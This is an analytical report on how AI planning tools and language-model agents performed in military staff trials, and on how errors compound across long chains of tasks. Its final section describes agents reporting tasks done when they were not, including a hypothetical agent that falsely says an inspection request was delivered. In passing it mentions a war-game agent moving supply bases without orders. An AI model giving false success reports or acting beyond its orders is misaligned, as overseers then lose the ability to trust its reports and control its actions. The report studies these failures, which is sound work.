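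The same experience also showed him a good use for the models. His team had them write several competing descriptions of the command's purpose, which took little effort. Each was coherent but failed at a different point, usually because it ranked one of the command's roles above another. The planners concluded that no single description would work and advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own mission. In the bridge example, a staff could ask the agent for two plans, one that puts stopping the tanks first and one that puts saving the bridge first. The plans would give the engineers opposite instructions for 03:00, and the commander could choose between them before the tanks arrived.

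## What military trials of AI planning found

A plan can set clear priorities and still be impossible to carry out. A course of action is viable if the force can execute it with the time, equipment and fuel it has, and it would achieve the commander's purpose.

Suppose the brigade asks for an air strike on the enemy tank battalion before it reaches the crossing. A planning tool proposes that two fighters attack the column at 09:40 with infrared-guided missiles, flying around the enemy's air defences while another aircraft jams the radars. An experienced officer might have written the same sentence, but the plan could fail for any of these reasons:

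- Low cloud covers the road, and the missiles cannot detect the tanks' heat through it.
- The base is 600 kilometres away, the detour adds 200 kilometres to the round trip, and waiting for the column burns enough fuel for another 200. That makes 1,600 kilometres, and the fighters can fly 1,500.
- The missiles have a range of 10 kilometres, while the air defences around the column can hit aircraft at 15.
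- The jamming aircraft has another task and cannot arrive before 09:55.

To find these errors, an officer has to check the plan against the forecast, a fuel table, a map of the air defences and another unit's schedule, because none of them shows in the plan's wording.

### Options in seconds

The US Air Force tests planning software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). For DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to build tools that rank the available weapons for a given target. They tried the tools in 45-minute simulations with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

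DASH-3, in September 2025, covered complete courses of action, including routes, timing and supporting aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes problems that ranged from an ordinary air strike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's official accounts are *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* for DASH-2 and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* for DASH-3.

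| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | Three options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Machine speed | Ten options in about eight seconds | Under a minute |
| Human quality | No rate published | 48% viable |
| Machine quality | About as accurate as humans | 97% viable for the best tool |

The Air Force said that the DASH-2 tools matched human accuracy. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that some of the machines' plans were not viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for a cloudy day. The Air Force's claim can still be true, because human plans fail too. Matching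 human accuracy may not be a high standard, if the humans' 48% in DASH-3 is any guide.

Large numbers of options make the remaining errors harder to manage. Two of the DASH-2 tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Henley reports that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. If a tool produced 300 options and 70% were valid, 90 would be invalid.

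The tools ranked their options, so an officer could read just the top two. If errors were independent, at least one of the two would be valid 91% of the time. But a tool that fails to account for cloud cover in one option will probably do the same in the other. The officer also still has to work out which option is valid.

### What the 97% measures

The DASH-3 result is the best published evidence for machine planning, and the gap between 97% and 48% is too wide to dismiss. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution.

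The organisers deliberately gave the human crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most crew members had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data they normally work with.

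People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables of how often each missile or jammer defeats its target. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools did not. That advantage would matter in a real war, where people also face stress and unfamiliar problems. But the company behind the 97% had first converted all the spreadsheets and narrative text into a form its software could use, and the machine's time of under a minute presumably excludes this work.

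Generating COAs is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for the human crews as a whole. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best crew, nor has it said how many plans it graded. If 29 of 30 plans were viable, the tool would score 97%, but its true rate could be as low as 83%. With 291 of 300, the true rate would be at least about 94%.

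Weather played only a limited part in DASH-3. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand, according to Henley. The tools may therefore have had few chances to repeat the weather-related mistake with infrared weapons that the general described from DASH-2.

The 97% is not a success rate for language-model agents, because it is unclear whether the winning tool used a language model. The Air Force has not named the companies or described their methods. The rate of more than 6,000 solutions an hour, or over 100 a minute, suggests that at least some DASH-2 tools used conventional software to work through combinations of aircraft and weapons. Ohlund did warn about language models that don't know military jargon, so some teams may have used them. He also said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, which is encouraging if the tools wrote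 their plans with language models but means little if they calculated them from a table.

Later experiments have linked the steps. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a May 2026 experiment in which the Air Force connected tools from different companies so that one proposed what to do about a target, another chose the weapons and a third built the course of action. One captain said his team completed five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week's practice, so the software may not account for all of the speedup. The results were still being analyzed in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

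Another sprint followed that month. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). The official accounts of both 2026 experiments give no viability rates.

### Two students against fourteen

The US Army's Command and General Staff College tested agents that certainly used language models. The task was mission analysis, the second step of the MDMP. Fourteen student officers did the analysis with little help from AI, while two others built agents on Vantage, a data platform from Palantir. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes how the agents divided the work:

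1. One agent read all the scenario documents and listed tasks, assumptions, shortages and risks.
2. Another read only the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine, and described the enemy and the terrain.
3. A third combined their output into a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing COAs.
4. A fourth, which had no access to the original documents, turned the results into a briefing.

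The 14 officers took about five hours, or about 70 person-hours in total. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents, for a total of four person-hours. Even if the agents' briefing had needed another 20 person-hours of correction, it would have saved about 46.

The experimenters rated the agents' briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% when they excluded slides that depended on visuals. They found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students'. But the agents could only describe maps and diagrams in words, which lowered the score for the section on enemy and terrain to 30%. The agents also left out items such as risk assessments, which the experimenters traced to gaps in the agents' instructions.

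"Equivalence" is a poor measure of quality, because the experimenters defined 100% as an exact match with the human product. If the agents found an enemy minefield that the 14 students had missed, the agents' briefing would score lower. The clearer mission statement could not raise the score either. The article gives no scoring guide and does not identify the graders.

The 90% score excludes the visual slides, which were a large part of the job. If every slide counted equally, they must have made up at least a third of the briefing to lower the score from 90% to 60%. They included the obstacle map and the diagram of likely enemy positions, which a commander needs to judge whether tanks can reach a bridge. The college also reported only one run, with one scenario and one team on each side, so a different pair of students might have produced a very different score.

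### Briefings that leave things out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI and Data Machines, scored mission analysis by 20 models against a checklist instead of a human briefing. The models wrote briefings on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. Planning experts had written the checklist's 1,257 pass-or-fail items in advance. Most were points that a sound briefing should contain, and the rest were specific mistakes it should avoid. Another language model graded the briefings. Where a majority of the four human planners agreed on a verdict, the grader matched it 78% of the time.

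The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefings included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that had to be inferred by combining several facts, and 33% of those that required a planning judgement. The models did well at carrying forward the limits set by higher headquarters and worst at identifying what the commander would need to know before later decisions, where they passed 31% of the items.

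About 60% of the failures on required points were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the briefing mentioned only "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, but a staff needs the governments' names to arrange landing rights. The briefings also made about four of the listed mistakes each, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact.

These results cast doubt on the Staff College's explanation for its agents' omissions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' instructions listed all twelve parts of a mission analysis, including risk, but the models still left out much of what the experts wanted. Better instructions may get a model to include a missing section without giving it the judgement to write that section well. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either.

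The test may still understate what the models can do. It limited each briefing to 3,000 words, or about 24 words per checklist item, and some models scored higher without the limit. Each model also received all the documents in one prompt, while an agent could have searched them again or checked its own draft. No human staff took the test, so nobody knows whether officers would score higher than 62%.

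Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every briefing on one crisis and four out of five on another, mid-sentence and without explanation, a problem that a headquarters would notice at once.

### Playing the plan against the enemy

Staffs analyse their courses of action by playing them out in war games. The Staff College has used language models to judge the result of each turn.

In a war game on 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers using AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two. The comparison in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) may overstate the software's benefit, because nine appears to be the two groups' combined total. Even so, they would have averaged 4.5 turns each, more than twice as many as the other groups.

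On the sixth turn, the agent found a fuel shortage that the officers planning supplies had missed at a staging base. Such an error makes a readable plan impossible to execute. The agent caught it by tracking fuel consumption across the whole operation, which the officers did not have time to do in the same detail.

The college had carefully structured the information it gave the agent. Officers entered every action in a spreadsheet with a fixed format for the phase, location, unit, task and purpose. A lettered and numbered grid replaced the map, and the agent had tables of the probability that a missile would destroy its target. Even so, the officers had to raise the agent's estimates of enemy lethality and stop it from moving supply bases without orders. Earlier versions without this structure lost track of the situation or favoured friendly forces too heavily.

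Another of the college's war games showed how sensitive the results are to wording. When students described every friendly action in detail, the agent consistently favoured their side. They then gave one agent a detailed description of a course of action and another agent only its main effort and key tasks. The shorter version produced more realistic results, according to Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026). A staff knows more about its own plan than about the enemy's, so it could bias the game in its own favour just by describing that plan thoroughly.

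In the same game, a friendly battalion of three companies attacked more than five enemy companies. The agent's result left the battalion at 75% strength and the enemy at 40%, which the students thought far too optimistic. The agent attributed this to aircraft and artillery that the students had assumed would have little effect. When they reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, the battalion fell to 55%.

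The students concluded that the agent's original logic was sound. But nobody compared its estimates with a real battle or an established combat model, so the reruns show only that the estimates moved in a sensible direction. The exercise was still useful because it exposed an assumption the staff had not noticed they were making.

### Arithmetic, maps and memory

The Army War College found more basic weaknesses in Scale AI's Donovan during a week-long war game in May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff report that when planners needed a movement time, Donovan gave a likely answer instead of calculating one. A column of 60 vehicles spaced 100 metres apart is about six kilometres long. At 30 kilometres an hour, its first vehicle covers 90 kilometres in three hours, and the last arrives 12 minutes later. A plausible answer of "three hours" could therefore leave the end of the column on a bridge when the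 next unit arrives.

Donovan was even less reliable when a calculation depended on geography. It also could not recall earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. The contract paid for licences but not for further development, so the supplier did not fix the faults. In another exercise that July, Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. Wilcox and Metcalf report that players took half an hour to see the flaw and that one player still deferred to Donovan.

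The War College's findings on arithmetic describe Donovan as it worked in 2025, not a permanent limit of language models. An agent with a route calculator does not need to guess a movement time if it calls the tool and enters the right figures. The July exercise used GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The Staff College's mission-analysis agents and one of its war games used equivalents of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Those results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. *MA-Bench* is much more current, since it included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

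A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in a large field exercise in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that his staff did not use them to develop courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". According to *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026), the staff did use them to analyze the mission, find weaknesses in its own courses of action and write orders. Bell set the commander's intent himself.

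Within half an hour of receiving orders from above, the brigade could send subordinate units a warning order, which gives them early notice of a mission. It finished its defence order 72 hours ahead of time, whereas brigades in this exercise usually publish theirs as the enemy's scouts arrive. The battalions used the extra time to rehearse and build more obstacles, and the defence held.

Writing for the Modern War Institute, three officers describe how their group drafted one order. The group talked through the plan for 20 minutes while software transcribed them, and an AI tool produced a first draft half an hour later. The tool put decisions that people had already made into the Army's format.

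Bell's account shows that a brigade can use language models under realistic pressure and benefit from the time they save, but it does not show how many errors the drafts contained. The staff chose not to have the models produce courses of action, so the account cannot show whether those would have been bad.

### When the tools did well

The best results came after people had turned a messy situation into something a computer could process. The company that won DASH-3 reworked every spreadsheet and narrative, the Staff College replaced the map with a grid, and Bell's officers settled the plan before the software wrote it down. The tools then had a clear task, such as searching through combinations, tracking fuel or formatting an order. *MA-Bench* gave the models incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents and left more of the interpretation to them, and even the best model missed more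 than a third of the items.

A headquarters can do much of the preparation in peacetime, by formatting its weapons data and connecting its fuel tables, but it has to process new reports during an operation. If a patrol reports a broken bridge, a person or an agent must mark the route as closed in the planning software. A mistake here could send tanks to the bridge even if the software's search is flawless.

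The Air Force could already estimate how much the companies' data preparation matters. All the DASH-3 teams received the same briefing, so the Air Force could publish each tool's viability rate with a description of how the company prepared the data. It could also rerun the winning tool on the original documents, and give the human crews problems from their own field with the data they normally use.

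## How errors build up over long chains of tasks

Most of the military trials tested one planning step at a time. A headquarters needs every step to go right to produce a sound order, so a small failure rate at each step can become a large one for the whole chain.

Suppose each step in a chain succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.97, all seven steps of the MDMP would succeed 81% of the time. DASH-3 tested one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's planning method. At the same p, all 13 would succeed 67% of the time.

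These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody has measured a 97% success rate for each step of staff work. They also assume that every step is equally hard, that errors occur independently, that a single error ruins the order, and that nobody corrects errors.

The formula also gives the longest chain an agent can manage at a given success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of finishing without an error falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. That chance falls to 50% after 23 steps for an agent that gets 97% of steps right, after 69 steps at 99%, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. The gain from 97% to 99% triples the length of chain the agent can handle, though it looks small in a test of single steps. To complete 13 steps 95% of the time, an agent would need to get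 99.6% of steps right.

### Corrected errors and shared errors

Real chains succeed more often than the formula predicts when an agent or an officer corrects mistakes along the way. If they correct half the errors at each step, the effective success rate per step rises from 97% to 98.5%, and a 13-step chain succeeds 82% of the time.

Agents can fix some mistakes on their own when a tool returns an error message, but a wrong assumption about the enemy produces no such message. In one of Roig's tests, the agent had to create files in a folder that didn't exist yet. An agent that overlooked this got an error and could then create the folder and try again. But agents in Roig's logs recovered inconsistently, and each failed attempt used one of an agent's 20 turns.

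The same error also often affects several steps. Imagine that a group of agents misreads the mission in 3% of cases, carries the misreading through all 13 steps and makes no other mistakes. Each step still has a 97% success rate, but 97% of the orders are entirely right, far more than the 67% the formula gives. The remaining 3% are wrong throughout, and a second agent running on the same model may misread the mission the same way.

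### Agents that see their own mistakes

The formula can also overestimate how well an agent will do, because the agent may become less accurate as it goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

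All but the smallest of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half its runs to contain a mistake.

The decline might have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes already in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. Length alone had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

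Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict text, because the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the history also helped the other models, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Most leading models now reason before answering, so a headquarters that uses them may see little self-conditioning. But in the adding task, a model could ignore its previous totals and calculate the sum from the words it was given. A planning agent that has finished mission analysis needs its own conclusions for the next step, so it cannot ignore them as easily.

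Encouragingly, the same paper reports that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words in a single turn and get the total right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 words for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made roughly one mistake per 10,000 additions.

### Documents that decay as agents edit them

Staff officers draft an order, split it into annexes for artillery, engineers and supply, and recombine it after each branch has changed its part. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured what happens to a document when language models repeatedly make edits of this kind.

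The researchers used pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, the model first splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields of work, using ten such round trips, or 20 edits. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model saw the damaged document but not its own earlier conversation.

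The table shows four of the models and how much of the original each preserved. The fourth column applies the simple formula to the result after two edits. A severe failure is a loss of at least ten percentage points in one round trip.

| Model | Preserved after 2 edits | Preserved after 20 edits | Formula's prediction for 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 81% | 72% | 38% |
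| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 73% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 72% | 56% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 15% | Under 1% | 96% |

The three strongest models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. These losses were smaller than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that easy documents survive every edit, while difficult ones take most of their damage early. Losses still continued over longer chains, and GPT-5.4 preserved 59% of the content after 100 edits.

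Severe failures caused about 80% of the total loss. Models completed many round trips almost perfectly, then ruined a large part of the document in a single one. An officer who checks the first three edits and finds no errors has therefore learned little about the next 17.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Alterations are harder to notice in a staff product, because a missing paragraph leaves a gap in the numbering but a changed grid reference looks like any other. The models also had more trouble splitting, merging and sorting documents than making local changes.

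Larger files led to worse results. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of a document of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 60% of one ten times as long. Its usual result was 72%, which rose to 78% when irrelevant documents were removed from its input and fell to 68% when it was given tools to read files, write files and run code. The researchers used a basic set-up for the tools and expect that better ones exist.

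Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models handled it without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. A headquarters that trusts an agent because it writes good software would be judging it on one of the fields where it performs best.

The 25% loss doesn't predict how much models would corrupt military orders, because Laban and colleagues chose edits that reorganise a whole document, and an officer more often asks for a new paragraph or a corrected time. The models they tested also date from early 2026 or before, and progress has been fast. Scores rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 72% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

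### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours.

A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, working out the fuel for each of 1,000 lorries is a short task, but turning a mission into an order is a long one because its parts depend on one another.

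METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks about six times each. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, with success falling as tasks get longer, and uses it to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Horizons have grown quickly. METR's first study, in March 2025, found that they doubled about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update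 puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

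Staff work may also be harder for agents than METR's main tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that software can check. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Estimating what an enemy commander will do next is more like these tasks than like repairing a program.

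The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own researchers' use of AI. For September 2026, it puts the best models' horizon at 80% success at 26.7 hours on the METR scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of 9 minutes. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which Naam converted from a different index of AI ability, and some of the tasks the companies' researchers set may have been impossible. Even so, errors of that kind would have to be very large to account for a gap of more than a hundredfold.

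### From even odds to 99%

A commander has little use for an agent that succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to convert a 50% horizon into one for higher success rates in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, however far it has got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then declines the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. At task length t, the chance of success is

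2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. This is the pⁿ formula again, with minutes in place of steps. For an agent with a 24-hour horizon, it gives these lengths:

| Success rate wanted | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7 hours 44 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours 39 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 21 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

METR's trend makes the formula less discouraging. To complete an eight-hour task 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 552 hours. If it started with a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, and that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 552 hours in about 14 months.

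Constant hazard fits the data only roughly. Under Ord's formula, the horizon at 80% success should be about a third of the one at 50%, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6. On METR's curve, it was only a little over one hour. METR (2026) attributed part of such gaps to occasional failures on tasks that should be very easy. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two, much closer to Ord's ratio. Some failures therefore seem unrelated to task length.

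METR also compared about a dozen curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A Weibull survival curve, which includes constant hazard as a special case but lets the risk rise or fall over time, predicted about as well as METR's own curve. The data do not clearly show which curve is better, but the choice greatly changes estimates at high success rates. For Opus 4.6, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes, while METR's curve, extended that far, gives less than half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

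The 21 minutes in the table also falls in a range where the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

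Failure also depends partly on the task, not only on chance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would have had the same outcome on only 3% of tasks. GPT-5 partly resembles the hypothetical agent A, which always failed the same tasks. A headquarters could trust such an agent with work longer than 21 minutes if trials had shown that it always handles that kind of work.

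### When several agents share the work

Developers often divide a long task among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, compared single agents with four arrangements of several agents, in 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task. Compared with a single agent, agents that worked separately and had their answers pooled at the end amplified errors 17.2-fold, while agents working under a coordinating agent amplified them 4.4-fold.

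These factors are more useful as a ranking. A single agent contains errors best, followed by multiple agents with a coordinator, then multiple agents without one. The factors cannot mean that 17 times as many tasks failed, because single agents already failed a large share of them.

Using several agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On financial analysis, which agents could divide up and do in parallel, a coordinated group scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every group of agents scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Searching twelve databases for an enemy unit resembles the financial analysis, so a group of agents may suit it well. The MDMP resembles the planning tasks, so a headquarters should not assume that seven specialised agents will do better than one agent with access to everything.

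Military designs still tend to use specialised agents. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible system for Brazil's armed forces. A coordinating agent would divide a request among specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data, and a human would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. The access limits are meant to protect secret information and reduce the damage a faulty agent can do, but they may also prevent an agent late in the chain from looking up what an earlier one left out.

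### One assumption on its way to an order

The Staff College's mission-analysis agents had this weakness because the agent that wrote the briefing received only the other agents' output. In the imaginary operation, 2nd Brigade is to cross the river at noon. An engineer report reads, "Bridge rated for 70 tonnes before the shelling. Not inspected since." Five agents then plan the operation.

| Agent | What it can read | What it writes |
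|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | The engineer report | "Assumption: the bridge still carries 70 tonnes (not inspected since the shelling)." |
| Course of action | The mission analysis | "COA 1: all tanks cross the bridge at noon. COA 2: one battalion feints north, then all tanks cross." |
| War game | The two COAs | "COA 1 has the brigade across by 14:00, COA 2 by 15:30." |
| Briefing | Summaries from the other three | "Both COAs are feasible. COA 1 is faster." |
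| Orders | The COA the commander approved | "Lead battalion crosses the bridge at 12:00." |

The shelling has cracked a support, and the bridge now carries 30 tonnes. The first tank weighs more than 60.

Unlike the invented fuel company, this error began as a reasonable assumption with a real source, but in both cases the doubt disappeared at the second step and the later agents worked correctly from what they received.

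The war game made things worse by seeming to add evidence. It treated the bridge as sound in both COAs, so it could show which was faster but not that both would fail. Choosing between them could not reveal the problem to the commander either. If the commander had asked the briefing agent whether the bridge would hold, the agent would have had only the word "feasible" on which to base an answer.

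### Human staffs lose information too

Errors also build up when people pass information along a chain. In the 1930s, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read a story and retell it from memory, each working from the previous person's version. The story became shorter and more conventional as unfamiliar details dropped out or changed into familiar ones. In the battalions Shattuck studied, the commander's intent was often lost in a single handover. The 2019 note about the school at Minab never reached the people choosing targets.

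People on a human staff can remember doubts that their documents omit. The engineer officer who wrote the report on the bridge usually attends the briefing and can object when someone calls both COAs feasible. A planner who sat through mission analysis may also write the order the next morning and remember a doubt that the slides left out. An agent that receives only a summary has no memory of the earlier work, and a headquarters that replaces the planner with five agents loses the planner's memory.

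Agents can recover faster than a human staff once someone finds the error. If engineers report at 08:00 that the bridge is unsafe, a human staff may need hours to redo its courses of action, and a tired staff may patch the old plan instead. Agents can rerun every step from the corrected assumption in minutes. Nobody seems to have given a human staff and a chain of agents the same problem with a planted error to see whose work suffers more.

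### Where checks do the most good

Splitting a long task into short ones improves reliability only if the pieces are checked and any errors repaired. If the chance of failure per hour is constant, an agent with a 24-hour horizon (the task length it completes half the time) will complete an eight-hour task 79% of the time, and will complete sixteen half-hour pieces in a row just as often.

In the simple model, the best place for a single check is the end. If a check after step 13, the last step, repairs 90% of the faulty orders, the success rate rises from 67% to 97%. The same check after step 7 raises it to only 82%, because it cannot catch later errors.

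But a check at the end may catch far fewer errors, as the bridge example shows. At mission analysis, a reader can see the words "not inspected since the shelling." By the time the order is ready, a reader would have to open the engineer report to find them, with no hint that the report matters. In the 13-step example, a final check has to catch at least 44% of the faulty orders to do better than a check after step 7 that catches 90%.

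A headquarters with time for two human checks should therefore put the first right after mission analysis, before the agents build courses of action on its assumptions. At that stage, a reviewer has perhaps ten assumptions to read and can send someone to test the doubtful ones. The second check should come just before the order goes out, to catch late errors before a battalion moves and can't be recalled. The Brazilian proposal requires human approval only at that later point, though Braga and colleagues also want to measure how many recommendations come with a complete trail back to their sources.

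Software can cover the steps in between. An ordinary program could copy the list of assumptions unchanged into every document, so that no agent can shorten it along the way. It could also compare each edited document with the previous version and stop the chain if anything changed that the edit did not call for. Since a few severe failures caused most of the damage in Laban and colleagues' tests, even a crude comparison might prevent much of it. After each check, the staff should save the approved text as the master copy and start the next agent in a new session from that copy, which keeps earlier mistakes out of its input.

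2nd Brigade could have made the early check at 06:00. An officer who read the assumption then would have had six hours to send engineers to the bridge or find another crossing.

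## Reports that an action was done when it was not

Suppose the officer does read the assumption about the bridge at 06:00 and tells an agent to ask the engineers for an inspection. The messaging tool returns an error because the engineers' address has changed. The agent replies, "The engineers have the request and will inspect the bridge by 09:00." The officer turns to other work, and at noon the first tank drives onto the bridge, which nobody has inspected.

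The agent's reply is a false success, a report that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. Here the system is whatever the agent was supposed to change, such as a database, a message queue or a folder of files. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define the failure by comparing two verdicts on the same goal g:

Φ(report, g) > Φ(record, g)

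The first verdict is 1 if the agent's final report presents the goal as achieved, and 0 if not. The second is 1 if the full record of the agent's actions shows that it achieved the goal, and 0 if not. The inequality holds only when the first verdict is 1 and the second is 0, meaning that the agent reported a success the record does not show.

### Mistake, invention or lie

If an agent reports that "the engineers have the request" when it never sent the request, it has made a false claim about its own work. This is a hallucination in the sense used earlier, because no source supports it, but it is much easier to check than a hallucination about the world, such as "the bridge passed inspection". The request can be checked in the message log, without sending anyone to the site as the bridge would require.

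An agent can also pass on a tool's mistake. If the messaging tool had returned "delivered" when the message was stuck at a relay station, the agent's report of success would still be false, but it would match everything in the agent's input. A human clerk with the same information would be mistaken, and the remedy would be to repair the tool.

Calling a false report deception requires evidence about why the agent made it. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour "upward deception", after management research on subordinates who mislead their superiors, but their definition doesn't mention intent. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, study the same behaviour and describe it as a mismatch between the report and the record, not as proof of intentional deception.

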